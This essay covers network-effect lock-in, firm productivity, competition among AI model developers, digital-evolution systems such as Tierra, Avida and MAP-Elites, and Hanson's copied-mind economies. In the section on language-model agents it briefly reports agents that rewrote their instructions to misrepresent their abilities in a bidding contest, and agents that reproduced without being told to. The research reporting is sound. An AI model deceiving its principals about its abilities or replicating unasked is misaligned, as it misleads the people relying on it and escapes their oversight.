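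Two technologies, A and B, become more useful as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Half of them have a taste for A and half for B. Let each earlier adopter add 1 to a technology's value, and let a buyer's taste for a favourite be worth 10. If a people have already chosen A and b people have chosen B, a buyer who likes B compares

a with b + 10.

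She buys B as long as A's lead, a − b, is below 10. While the lead is small, everyone buys what they like, and each buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Eventually it passes 10 in one direction, on average after 121 buyers (11²). From then on, even people who like the other technology choose the leader, so the leader's share approaches 100%. Tastes worth 100 would delay this until about 10,000 people had bought, but would not prevent it.

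The result depends on a technology's value rising without limit as more people adopt it. If adoption adds no value, each technology ends up with about half the buyers. If the benefits of adoption level off at 8, a taste worth 10 always outweighs them, so both technologies last. If a technology gets worse as it becomes crowded, buyers turn to the less popular one, so each has an advantage when it is rare.

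The better technology does not always win. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adopter, while B starts at 5 and gains 2. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 buyers, A is worth 110, but B would have been worth 205 if they had all chosen it instead. A subsidy of a little over 5 could have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, but the 101st would need more than 105. The 1989 paper adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, because buyers who expect a technology to win have a reason to adopt it early.

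### The keyboard dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY survived because typists learned the layout offices used, offices bought the layout typists knew, and retraining was costly. It stayed in place even after August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes David's claim that competition had driven the industry "prematurely" into a standard.

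Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They noted that Dvorak himself may have helped run the US Navy trials that favoured his keyboard. Three ergonomic studies they cited put the Dvorak keyboard's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. A typist who spent 100 hours retraining to type 5% faster would need about 2,100 hours of typing to get that time back, so many typists could sensibly stay with QWERTY even if the Dvorak keyboard was slightly better.

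The two sides disagree about whether the market chose badly, but neither denies that one layout won. There was still room for many manufacturers, since any of them could build QWERTY machines. The same is true of railway gauges. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its neighbours use it, but that the gauge is a technique, not a product. It can spread across a continent without putting any railway company out of business.

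### Why inefficient firms survive

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove the inefficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews a large body of evidence for these differences, which are usually measured by total factor productivity, the output that a producer gets from given amounts of labour, capital, energy and materials. Within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, Syverson found that the logarithm of productivity was on average 0.651 higher for the plant at the 90th percentile than for the plant at the 10th, so the more productive plant makes almost twice as much (e^0.651 ≈ 1.92) from the same inputs. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Syverson did not consider American factories unusual in this respect.

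Factors inside firms, such as better management, more skilled workers or longer experience with a product, explain why firms differ but not why customers keep buying from the worse ones. Syverson and others looked for an explanation in conditions outside the firm, including weak competition and regulation. Distance also matters for products like wet concrete, which hardens within hours, so a plant competes only with others nearby. In earlier work, Syverson had found smaller productivity gaps in areas with denser demand for concrete, where builders could more easily switch suppliers.

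Markets also reward the ability to charge high prices, as well as efficiency. Most early studies of productivity divided a producer's revenue by its inputs, which mixes the two together. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) separates them by studying industries with separate data on quantities and prices. For example, suppose one bakery turns $80 of inputs into 100 loaves and sells them for $1 each, while another gets only 80 loaves from the same inputs but sells them for $1.30 each beside a busy station. The less efficient bakery has the higher revenue ($104 against $100) and makes $24 in profit instead of $20, so it could survive a rent increase that would close the more efficient one.

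Foster and colleagues found that physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so the revenue measure had understated their advantage. Earlier research had underestimated how much efficiency and demand each affected survival. New producers also charged less than established ones, which made them look less efficient than they were. Selection on profit therefore removes inefficient firms, but an inefficient firm can survive if its customers value something else about it, and an efficient firm can fail if few people want to buy from it.

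### Superstars and specialists

Better communications and wider trade can make it easier for customers to reach the best firm. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to explain why workers' share of national income had fallen in the United States and many other countries. It argued that sales move towards the most productive firms in each industry, which spend a smaller part of their revenue on labour. Suppose the leading firm pays 50% of its revenue to workers and its rivals pay 70%. If the leader's share of sales rises from 20% to 60%, labour's share of the industry's revenue falls from 66% to 58%, even though each firm still pays workers the same percentage of its revenue.

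Autor and colleagues tested this against data on individual firms from the US Economic Census, going back to 1982. Labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, as they had predicted, and similar patterns appeared in other countries. However, concentration can also rise because firms buy up rivals or keep newcomers out, which some economists think explains much of the rise in the United States. A national chain can also raise concentration across a country while adding a shop to each town it enters.

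The sociologist Glenn Carroll found that concentration at the centre of a market can help small firms at its edges. When many middle-sized firms compete, each looks for customers with slightly different tastes, and together they cover most of the market. Economies of scale then eliminate most of these firms, and the survivors aim at the average customer. Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan argue in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning* that, under certain conditions, this improves the chances of specialist firms.

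American brewing is the best-known case. By the early 1980s the country had fewer than 50 breweries, and the leading brands tasted almost the same. In 1999 it had 417 microbreweries, 928 brewpubs and 38 regional specialty breweries, according to UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*. Many of their customers wanted beer that had more flavour and came from a small brewer, so a specialist that grew too large could lose the small-brewer identity that attracted them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) reports that craft brewing gave the United States more firms and more varied beer than Germany. Legal changes also helped, as Congress cut the tax on small brewers' beer in 1976 and many states later lifted bans on pubs that brewed their own.

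How much these small breweries add to diversity depends on the measure. If three mass producers each had 30% of sales and the 1,383 small ones shared the remaining 10%, a drinker could choose among 1,386 brewers, but the effective number of brewers at order 2 would be 3.7.

### Becoming alike without anyone failing

Firms may become alike even if they all survive. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field become so similar, none of which requires selection. Governments and powerful customers demand the same procedures from everyone. Managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that appear successful, as Japan's government did in the late nineteenth century when it modelled its navy on Britain's and its police on France's. Professionals who trained at the same schools carry the same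 ideas from one employer to the next.

DiMaggio and Powell stressed that none of this has to make an organisation more efficient. An unusual hospital may adopt a standard management structure because regulators and donors trust that structure, even if patients are treated no better. The convergence can also be shallow, since organisations may copy a rival's formal structure while their staff work as before. To separate imitation from selection, researchers have to follow individual organisations. If the unusual ones close, selection is at work, but if they stay open and change their habits, imitation is the better explanation.

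### The market for AI models

AI developers face some of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. A developer that spends $340 million on training and sells 100 trillion tokens must earn $3.40 per million tokens to recover that cost, while a rival with the same costs and ten times the sales needs only 34 cents. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that training cost $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but only $5.4 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Du attributes the 63-fold gap to the design of DeepSeek-V3, which needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Such estimates usually leave out failed experiments and earlier research, so entering the market costs more than they suggest.

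Many new developers have entered the market for AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for these models, the number of models rose from 253 to 651 during 2025 and the number of developers from 43 to 85. Most newcomers released open models, whose weights anyone can download, while the number of developers with closed models hardly changed. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) likewise finds that nearly half of all foundation models come from organisations that are small or have released only one model.

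Prices fell just as fast. By late 2025, models as capable as the best of 2023 cost about a thousandth as much, according to Demirer and colleagues. Prices have continued to fall. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens dropped by 21% in one month among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp.

It is harder to tell whether sales have become less concentrated. Du calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of all firms' squared percentage shares. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms at order 2, which rose from 2.2 to 4.8. But Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports the opposite trend in business spending on direct access to models. Between 2025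 and 2026, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The effective number of firms calculated from these shares fell from about 3.5 to 2.4.

The two sources may disagree partly because Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, but they probably also measure different things. Du gives DeepSeek alone 13% of the market, while in Menlo's data all open models together receive 4% of spending, although they account for 19% of usage. A survey of agent platforms in Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, ranks the leading developers differently.

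| Measure, August to October 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of 162 firms naming it their main agent platform (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Share of Ramp's business customers paying it (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |

So far, early leads have not locked customers in. Buyers in Arthur's model choose only once, but a business can change its AI supplier from month to month. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI in October 2026, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. But in Demirer's data, most firms that used several models gave over 90% of their work to one.

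Agent platforms could make switching harder, because a company that builds its procedures around one supplier's tools has to rebuild them to leave. In Marshall's survey, 69% of firms that used OpenAI's platform had made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's.

Imitation is visible as well. Kharazian described SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as following Anthropic's path from a coding tool to a popular general agent. In October the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. One more competitor had entered the market with much the same plan as the leader. (How similar the models' answers are is a separate matter.)

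### Price against ability

Open and closed models coexist partly because mistakes hurt some customers more than others. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open model for coding and agents. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast and cost $1.41 per task, a tenth as much as Opus 5.5.

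These figures imply about $14.10 per task for Opus 5.5. Let H be the cost of having a person repair a failed task. The expected cost of a finished task is then

1.41 + 0.346H for Ergo, and 14.10 + 0.147H for Opus 5.5.

The two models have the same total cost when H, the cost of fixing a failure, is about $64. A firm that can fix a failure for $20 saves money with Ergo, while one that pays an engineer $200 saves money with Opus 5.5. Neither model displaces the other as long as both kinds of customer exist and a failure costs them nothing beyond the repair.

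The size of the gap also varies with the work. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1% (Amazon, 2026), but Ergo is slightly ahead on DeepSWE, a public coding test. On Amazon's main coding test, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was less accurate, slower and slightly more expensive than Ergo, so it would have no niche if the market consisted only of that kind of work. But it beats Ergo on DeepSWE and several other public tests. Amazon drew its private tasks from its own businesses, which may favour its own model.

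Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts a similar division, in which low-value users move to cheap open models, high-value users keep premium ones, and owners of premium models respond by cutting prices for the customers in between. The premium niche may be narrow, because 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. But it has not shrunk yet. According to Menlo Ventures, the developers of the most advanced models increased their share of all business spending on AI from 50% to 69% in a year.

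Customers also need different kinds of work done. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every use, and that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took business from older Sonnet models. This resembles Chesson's condition for coexistence, in which each type limits itself more than it limits its competitors. But the evidence covers only the short run, and a better rival might still draw those customers away over several years.

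Competition among users could add to the variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) shows in a formal model that producers who compete for attention have a reason to avoid the AI model everyone else uses. If one topic attracts 10,000 readers and another 6,000, two writers who both choose the bigger topic get 5,000 each, and either could get 6,000 by switching. The effect depends on customers valuing novelty. It wouldn't arise between two accountants who ask an AI for the tax due on the same income, because both want the same answer.

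### The rules that keep suppliers apart

All of these markets have rules, and some of their variety depends on them. OpenRouter's common interface lets customers switch models easily, which helps keep many suppliers in business. Property rights determine who may copy a model. More than 20 companies sell access to some open models, which pushes prices down, whereas the owner of a closed model can keep its price higher. Ergo falls between the two. Anyone may modify and redistribute it, subject to conditions, but companies with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months need a separate agreement with Amazon before selling access to it.

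National borders create another niche. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and two start-ups among the suppliers of open models to American companies that want an alternative to Chinese models. If buyers didn't care where a model came from, some of these suppliers might have no customers.

A list of models can also exaggerate the number of independent owners. Amazon sells Anthropic's models alongside its own and has invested $8 billion in the company. As Fried notes, Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it, which a developer without data centres cannot do. Antitrust law sets some limits on such advantages. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, to stop it from using its power in one market to shut competitors out of the next. US regulators also use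 the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to decide which mergers to examine. Du classed the AI market of early 2026 as "moderately concentrated" because its index was below 2,500, but under the 2023 US merger guidelines any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

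## What happens when computer programs compete?

Researchers who study competing computer programs can set every rule, from how long a program lasts to how often it is copied incorrectly. They can then change just one rule and rerun the competition to see which programs survive. Economists can rarely do this with firms in a market.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, an early world of this kind built by the biologist Thomas Ray. Its programs compete for processor time and for space in a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. It measures its length using markers at its beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program. Once about 375 programs and their unfinished copies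 fill 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors move up the queue. Copying usually flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so some offspring differ from their parents.

### Parasites and short programs

A program in Tierra can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run other programs' code, which makes parasites possible. One flipped bit can turn the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into a second end marker. The altered program measures itself as 45 instructions long, so it copies only that much and leaves out the copying routine. Its offspring can't multiply alone, but they can run a neighbour's copying routine, much as parasitic RNA uses enzyme made from other strands. Their short length gives them an advantage over their hosts. When hosts become scarce, though, most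 parasites have no copying routine within reach, and the reaper removes them. The ancestor and the parasite therefore persisted together in a repeating cycle.

Some programs of 79 instructions soon evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite got past it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct, leaving a community of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions that could multiply only in groups then came to dominate, until 27-instruction cheats settled between group members and exploited them.

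The rule for sharing processor time strongly affected program length. Equal turns favour short programs, and in runs that used them some programs shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions. The shortest needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy, so it could make 5.7 times as many copies in the same time. If turns had been proportional to length, the ancestor would have received 3.6 times as much time as the short program, whose advantage would have fallen to 1.6 times as many copies. In long runs with proportional turns, programs of eighty-odd instructions dominated for at least 178 million steps. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million steps.

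Tierra's diversity came mostly from program lengths replacing one another over time. About a dozen lengths coexisted after the first 100 million steps. In a run of 2.56 billion steps, 1,180 lengths appeared, but only 367 ever reached a population of five. Among the longer programs, one or two lengths usually dominated for long periods, with chaotic intervals in which none did. Two communities died out after their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. At one error per 1,000 instructions, about 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error, compared with 75% of copies of a 1,400-instruction program. Ray suspected that no program could still copy itself reliably, which is the problem Eigen's error threshold describes.

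To study coexistence separately from evolution, Ray turned mutation off. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted, but 79-instruction programs eliminated 93-instruction ones after about six million steps. He then started a community of self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated this with one type of parasite added, 15 of the 20 lengths survived alongside it. Ray saw this as a "keystone" effect, like that of the starfish in Paine's experiment.

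The evidence for this effect is a single comparison, but later work on Tierra helps explain when it should occur. *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* describes adding predators to Tierra. The predators kept competing prey types coexisting when they ate disproportionately many of the most common type, but not when they ate each type in proportion to its numbers. Suppose there are 90 prey of one type and 10 of another, and predators eat 20. If they eat 18 and 2, the ratio stays at 9 to 1, but if all 20 are of the common type, it falls to 7 to 1.

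### Separate resources in Avida

All of Tierra's programs needed the same processor time and memory. Avida, a later system, can offer its programs several separate resources. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (Chow, Wilke and colleagues, 2004), populations of 3,000 programs could earn extra energy by performing any of nine logical operations. Each operation drew on its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate, so programs earned less from an operation as more of them performed it. The populations had no parasites or separate habitats. Each descended from one program that could copy itself but perform none of the operations.

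The researchers varied the supply of resources about a millionfold and ran 25 populations at each level. Diversity was highest at intermediate levels, where as many as six species evolved and coexisted. They defined a species as a cluster of programs closely related by ancestry. In the community they examined in most detail, each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did. When they turned off mutation, the community was stable and species could increase when rare. Occasionally a new species displaced two old ones, but the number of species often recovered.

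When resources were very scarce, the extra energy was too little to make the operations worth performing, so no program gained by specialising. When resources were very abundant, the program that copied itself fastest took over. Suppose a program can use at most one unit of a resource per round. If 600 units arrive and all 3,000 programs share them, each gets 0.2, while the first program to use a different resource gets a full unit. If 6,000 units arrive, every program gets a full unit whatever the others do, so being different brings no advantage and only speed matters.

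This loss of diversity depends on the cap of 3,000 programs. If the population could keep growing, as Bostrom expected of software minds, it would eventually make resources scarce again. The result for low supply does not hold in every model. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* presents a later model in which abundant resources also leave close to one type, but the number of types keeps rising as resources become scarcer.

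### Reserving places for difference

Engineers also use artificial evolution to search for good designs, and they often find that selection removes variety too soon, a problem called premature convergence. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that in a single population, an early program with a high score can supply most of the parents, leaving other promising approaches unexplored. For example, one approach might start with a score of 7 and never get past 8, while another starts at 4 but could reach 10 after several changes. Selection is likely to discard the second approach before anyone discovers those changes.

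One remedy is fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed in 1987. It lowers a program's score more when there are more programs like it. The simplest version divides the score by the number of programs using the same approach. Suppose 80 programs use one of two approaches, worth 10 and 6. Without sharing, the first approach takes over, but with sharing, the two balance when 50 programs use the first and 30 use the second, because 10/50 = 6/30. As in Avida, each approach has an advantage when rare, but here the advantage comes from the scoring rule rather than from a shortage of resources.

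MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), reserves places for different kinds of program. The user chooses some features and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds one program, and a new program enters only if the cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. *RankEvolve* (2026), for example, uses a grid based on a program's length and how much its text differs from the rest of the population.

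Imagine a grid with two program lengths and two levels of memory use. Three new programs arrive. Two are long and use little memory, and the first scores 10 and the second 8. The other is short, uses a lot of memory and scores 5.

| Kind of program | Score at the start | Scores kept by the grid | Scores kept if only the best four survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, little memory | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short, much memory | 4 | 5 | none |
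| Long, little memory | 9 | 10 | 10, 9 and 8 |
| Long, much memory | 5 | 5 | none |

The program that scores 5 enters the grid because the program in its cell scores only 4, while the program that scores 8 is rejected because its cell already holds one that scores 10. Four kinds survive because the designer divided the grid into four cells. If the designer had ignored memory use, only two programs would remain, and with a single cell, only one would. The diversity therefore comes from a rule imposed on the competition and lasts only as long as someone enforces that rule.

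AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies similar ideas to programs that language models write (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). People supply a starting program and a way to score the results. Language models then propose changes, the system tests them, and promising programs go into a database from which the system draws parents for later programs. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years.

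MAP-Elites and separate "islands" of programs inspired the design of AlphaEvolve's database, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers gave no further details. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says that such methods balance a program's score against variety in features such as length and complexity. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid. The islands evolve separately, but the best programs occasionally move between them, so a good idea can spread without immediately taking over every island.

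*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared grids with a rule that admits a new program only if it beats the worst one in the population. On the mathematical problems it tested, only the versions with grids surpassed AlphaEvolve's results. But engineers value the variety that grids preserve mainly as a way to find a better answer. At the end of a search, AlphaEvolve's user receives the best program, and the others are no longer needed.

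### Does skill leave fewer ways to play?

Competitors can also keep one another alive when each beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. This kept three strains of *E. coli* alive on undisturbed plates. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing overall strength and width representing the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. That number is greatest at middling strength and falls towards the best play.

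Long games such as Go provably contain enormous cycles of strategies. Go players can use their early moves to send coded messages while either player can still win. In principle, each strategy could announce its identity this way and then win or lose according to a prearranged list. This allows any pattern of results, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies are weak because they sometimes lose on purpose, so the proof doesn't show that serious competitors would get caught in such cycles.

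Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly standard search programs of varying strength. They looked for a mixture of strategies that no single strategy could beat on average, put its members in the top group, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. In games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the groups were largest in the middle and much smaller near the top. In a separate training experiment, small populations kept cycling through strategies, but large enough ones nearly always reached the strongest strategy. Variety helped the agents improve, but most of it was unnecessary once they had.

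If contests between AI agents have this shape, better agents would have fewer styles to choose from, and cycles would protect fewer types. But the evidence comes from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and some were tiny, such as Go on a 3 × 3 board. Even there, the strongest group contained several strategies. The sample also included very few of the possible strategies, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷.

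Colonel Blotto, a game invented for theorists, has a different shape. Players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and any fixed division loses to some other one. In this game, the groups kept growing as skill increased. Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that people prefer games that reward practice and allow different styles, which would favour the spinning-top shape. People didn't choose markets or wars for entertainment, so these could resemble Blotto more than chess. But a single Blotto player can switch randomly between many plans, so a game that requires many strategies doesn't necessarily support many players.

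### Convergence in Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs attack one another in shared memory. The goal is to crash the opponents and be the last program running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify such programs. They ran the process 96 times, starting from a different human-written program each time. In each round of a run, they searched for a new program that would do well against that run's earlier champions.

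Repeated rounds against changing opponents made the new programs better at beating opponents they had not faced during the search. Specialists evolved against a single opponent were less versatile. In an earlier test, the researchers had evolved one specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Together the specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of those programs, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%.

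The researchers then measured each program's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written opponents, and compared code using numerical summaries of the text. Over the rounds, programs from the 96 runs came to behave more alike, but their code did not become more similar. Tenaillon and colleagues had found a similar difference in their heat-adapted bacteria, which had mutations in the same genes far more often than they had identical mutations.

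The convergence was weak. It appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs, and their fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Summaries of text might also miss similarities in how two programs work. More importantly, the 96 runs never competed with one another, so the experiment cannot show whether one champion would have eliminated the rest in a shared memory.

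The number of three-way cycles also fell by 77% when a new program had to compete against as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. This is only weak support for the spinning-top idea, because the rule rewarded programs for beating the whole series. The researchers also used MAP-Elites within each round, with a grid based on memory use and the number of processes a program started. When they reduced the grid to one cell, the search produced worse programs.

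### Selection among language-model agents

Most experiments with language-model agents keep the underlying model fixed and let the agents' instructions change. The process that rewrites the instructions can then favor certain changes even without selection. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although nothing rewarded accuracy. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model that reworded the instructions may also have tended to make them more careful. If so, the fee in their token market, which drove accuracy down to 10%, overcame that tendency.

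Their results also show that selection can change a trait it doesn't directly target. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and the number of tokens used had a correlation of 0.82, so a fee on tokens alone also selected against accuracy. Two populations under pressure to save different resources could both lose a shared ability if it required a lot of each resource.

The outcome also depends on the underlying model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents decided how much to donate to one another, and the more successful half survived each generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no version that removed agents at random, so it could not separate the effect of selection from each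 model's habits in writing new strategies.

Agents can also change without any being replaced. In a bidding contest that Ying and colleagues ran in 2026, agents rewrote their own instructions and began to misrepresent their abilities to win contracts. Variety can also appear where there is little selection. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents with plentiful resources reproduced without being told to, and did so at widely different energy levels even though they had all started from the same conditions. Very few died during the 200 steps, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether those differences would survive competition. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments that pitted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against classic strategies for repeated games. In one tournament, the experimenters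 added a randomly acting agent in every phase to keep the population from stabilizing.

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulations, the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, while the random-removal market replaced two. The accuracy market's 5.1 surviving lineages might therefore have dwindled further in a longer run. Neither market gave an agent any advantage for being rare, because an answer earned 100 units no matter how many other agents supplied one. In Avida, when rarity brought no advantage, a single dominant species was left even though the programs had nine different resources to use.

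## How would exact copying and deliberate design change selection among digital minds?

Tierra's programs varied because copying sometimes went wrong. Digital minds, meaning software that can do the work of a human mind, need not vary this way. Bostrom pointed out that whoever copied such a mind could check several times that the copy was identical before running it. An engineer could also encrypt a replicator's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the replicator. With errors this rare, the error threshold would no longer limit how complex a copied mind could be.

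A child inherits about half of each parent's genes and none of what the parents have learned, whereas a copied mind inherits everything. In Price's equation, exact copying sets the term for changes between parent and offspring to zero, which leaves only selection among existing types. New differences must then come from learning, design or parts exchanged between minds.

Exact copying also speeds up selection. A type with a 1% advantage normally needs hundreds of generations to take over. But a company that runs 10,000 copies of one mind can replace them all overnight with copies of another that does the same work 1% more cheaply. The company has to notice the difference first, so an advantage too small for its tests to detect may still spread slowly.

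### Parts, archives and foresight

Digital minds might exchange whole skills, much as some bacteria exchange genes. If a mind needs ten modules and each comes in five versions, nearly ten million minds are possible, but competition could still reduce them to one. If every module works equally well with every other, buyers can choose the best version of each and all end up with the same combination. Several combinations can last only if modules have to fit one another or buyers want different things. Exchange also lets a lineage adopt a rival's best module instead of losing to it, so more lineages might survive while becoming more alike.

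Stored copies make a design's extinction reversible. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagined an economy of "ems", computer models of particular human brains, and estimated that they could afford to save copies of themselves at least once every five minutes of their own time. An abandoned design could return when conditions changed. If electricity became expensive, for example, a slow design that uses little power might be worth running again. But an archived mind does no work and owns nothing unless someone runs it. Owners can also use archives to reduce variety by replacing copies that have changed with the original.

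Designers can add variety that blind selection would not produce, because they can keep improving a weak prototype until it becomes useful. But foresight can also eliminate types before they compete. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected investors who lent money for new copies to choose capable people who would work for very little, since they would be the most likely to repay it. Bostrom thought countries expecting to fall behind might give up costly ways of life before any rival overtook them.

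### A few people, copied many times

Hanson's 1994 article explains the basic process with a contract lawyer who exists as software. She agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. As the copies multiply, wages fall to the lowest level that she, or another lawyer like her, will accept. Most other contract lawyers lose their jobs, and many of those still working are her copies. If another trade pays enough to cover the cost of learning it, some copies will train for that trade.

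In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. A large clan can spread the cost of training over more copies. If training a surgeon costs $1 million, a clan that supplies a million surgeons pays $1 for each, while a clan that supplies a thousand pays $1,000. Hanson expected competition to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of computer hardware, so small clans would have little money to cover the difference. He predicted that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, or about one founder for every eight million people alive today. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thought that so few founders could supply all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needed.

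Hanson expected a few clans to dominate each occupation, and probably none to make up more than a third of all ems. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared clans to brands of food and sporting goods. A few brands held most of the market in most product categories, but none of the 1,171 brands in the data held more than 75% of its category. The comparison may exaggerate how many clans would survive, because shoppers differ in taste, while employers who need the same legal work may all want the same lawyer. One commenter on the blog argued that cheap copying removes any economic reason to hire the second-best expert.

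Hanson replied that clans would set a minimum price for their members' work, because otherwise nobody would recover the cost of training them. Even so, one clan could still shut out its rivals. If it does 10% more work per hour than the next best clan, it can charge nearly 10% more per hour and still cost the employer less for the same work.

The winners might also succeed because they were copied early. Hanson suggested in a 1994 article that if scanning brains were very expensive, or computers very cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Those people would have more experience and a proven record by the time others arrived. Hanson thought that delaying the technology would strengthen this advantage, because computers would be cheaper when the first copies appeared.

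The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that employers would choose the most "robot-like" humans, such as humble workaholics with little personal life. He thought such heavy selection invalidated most of the predictions that Hanson had based on how people usually behave. If Caplan is right, even a thousand clans could contain very little variety of character.

Scott Alexander thought that altering minds would take this further. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he noted that Hanson allowed for small changes to ems, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander expected employers to add permanent stimulants and perhaps control workers' feelings of reward, which might leave workers unable to think about anything except their task. Clans with different founders could then become almost indistinguishable at work, and counting the clans would not reveal this loss of diversity.

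Alexander also doubted that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI, since engineers had built aeroplanes without copying birds in detail. Language models did reach the labour market first. Hanson's argument about training costs applies to them, because a company can train one model and run many copies. His assumption that engineers can make only limited changes to a mind does not apply to language models, because AI developers can build new designs. This gives developers more ways to create variety than Hanson's ems would have.

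### Groups of copies that act as one

Copies of one mind might also act together as a group. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims.

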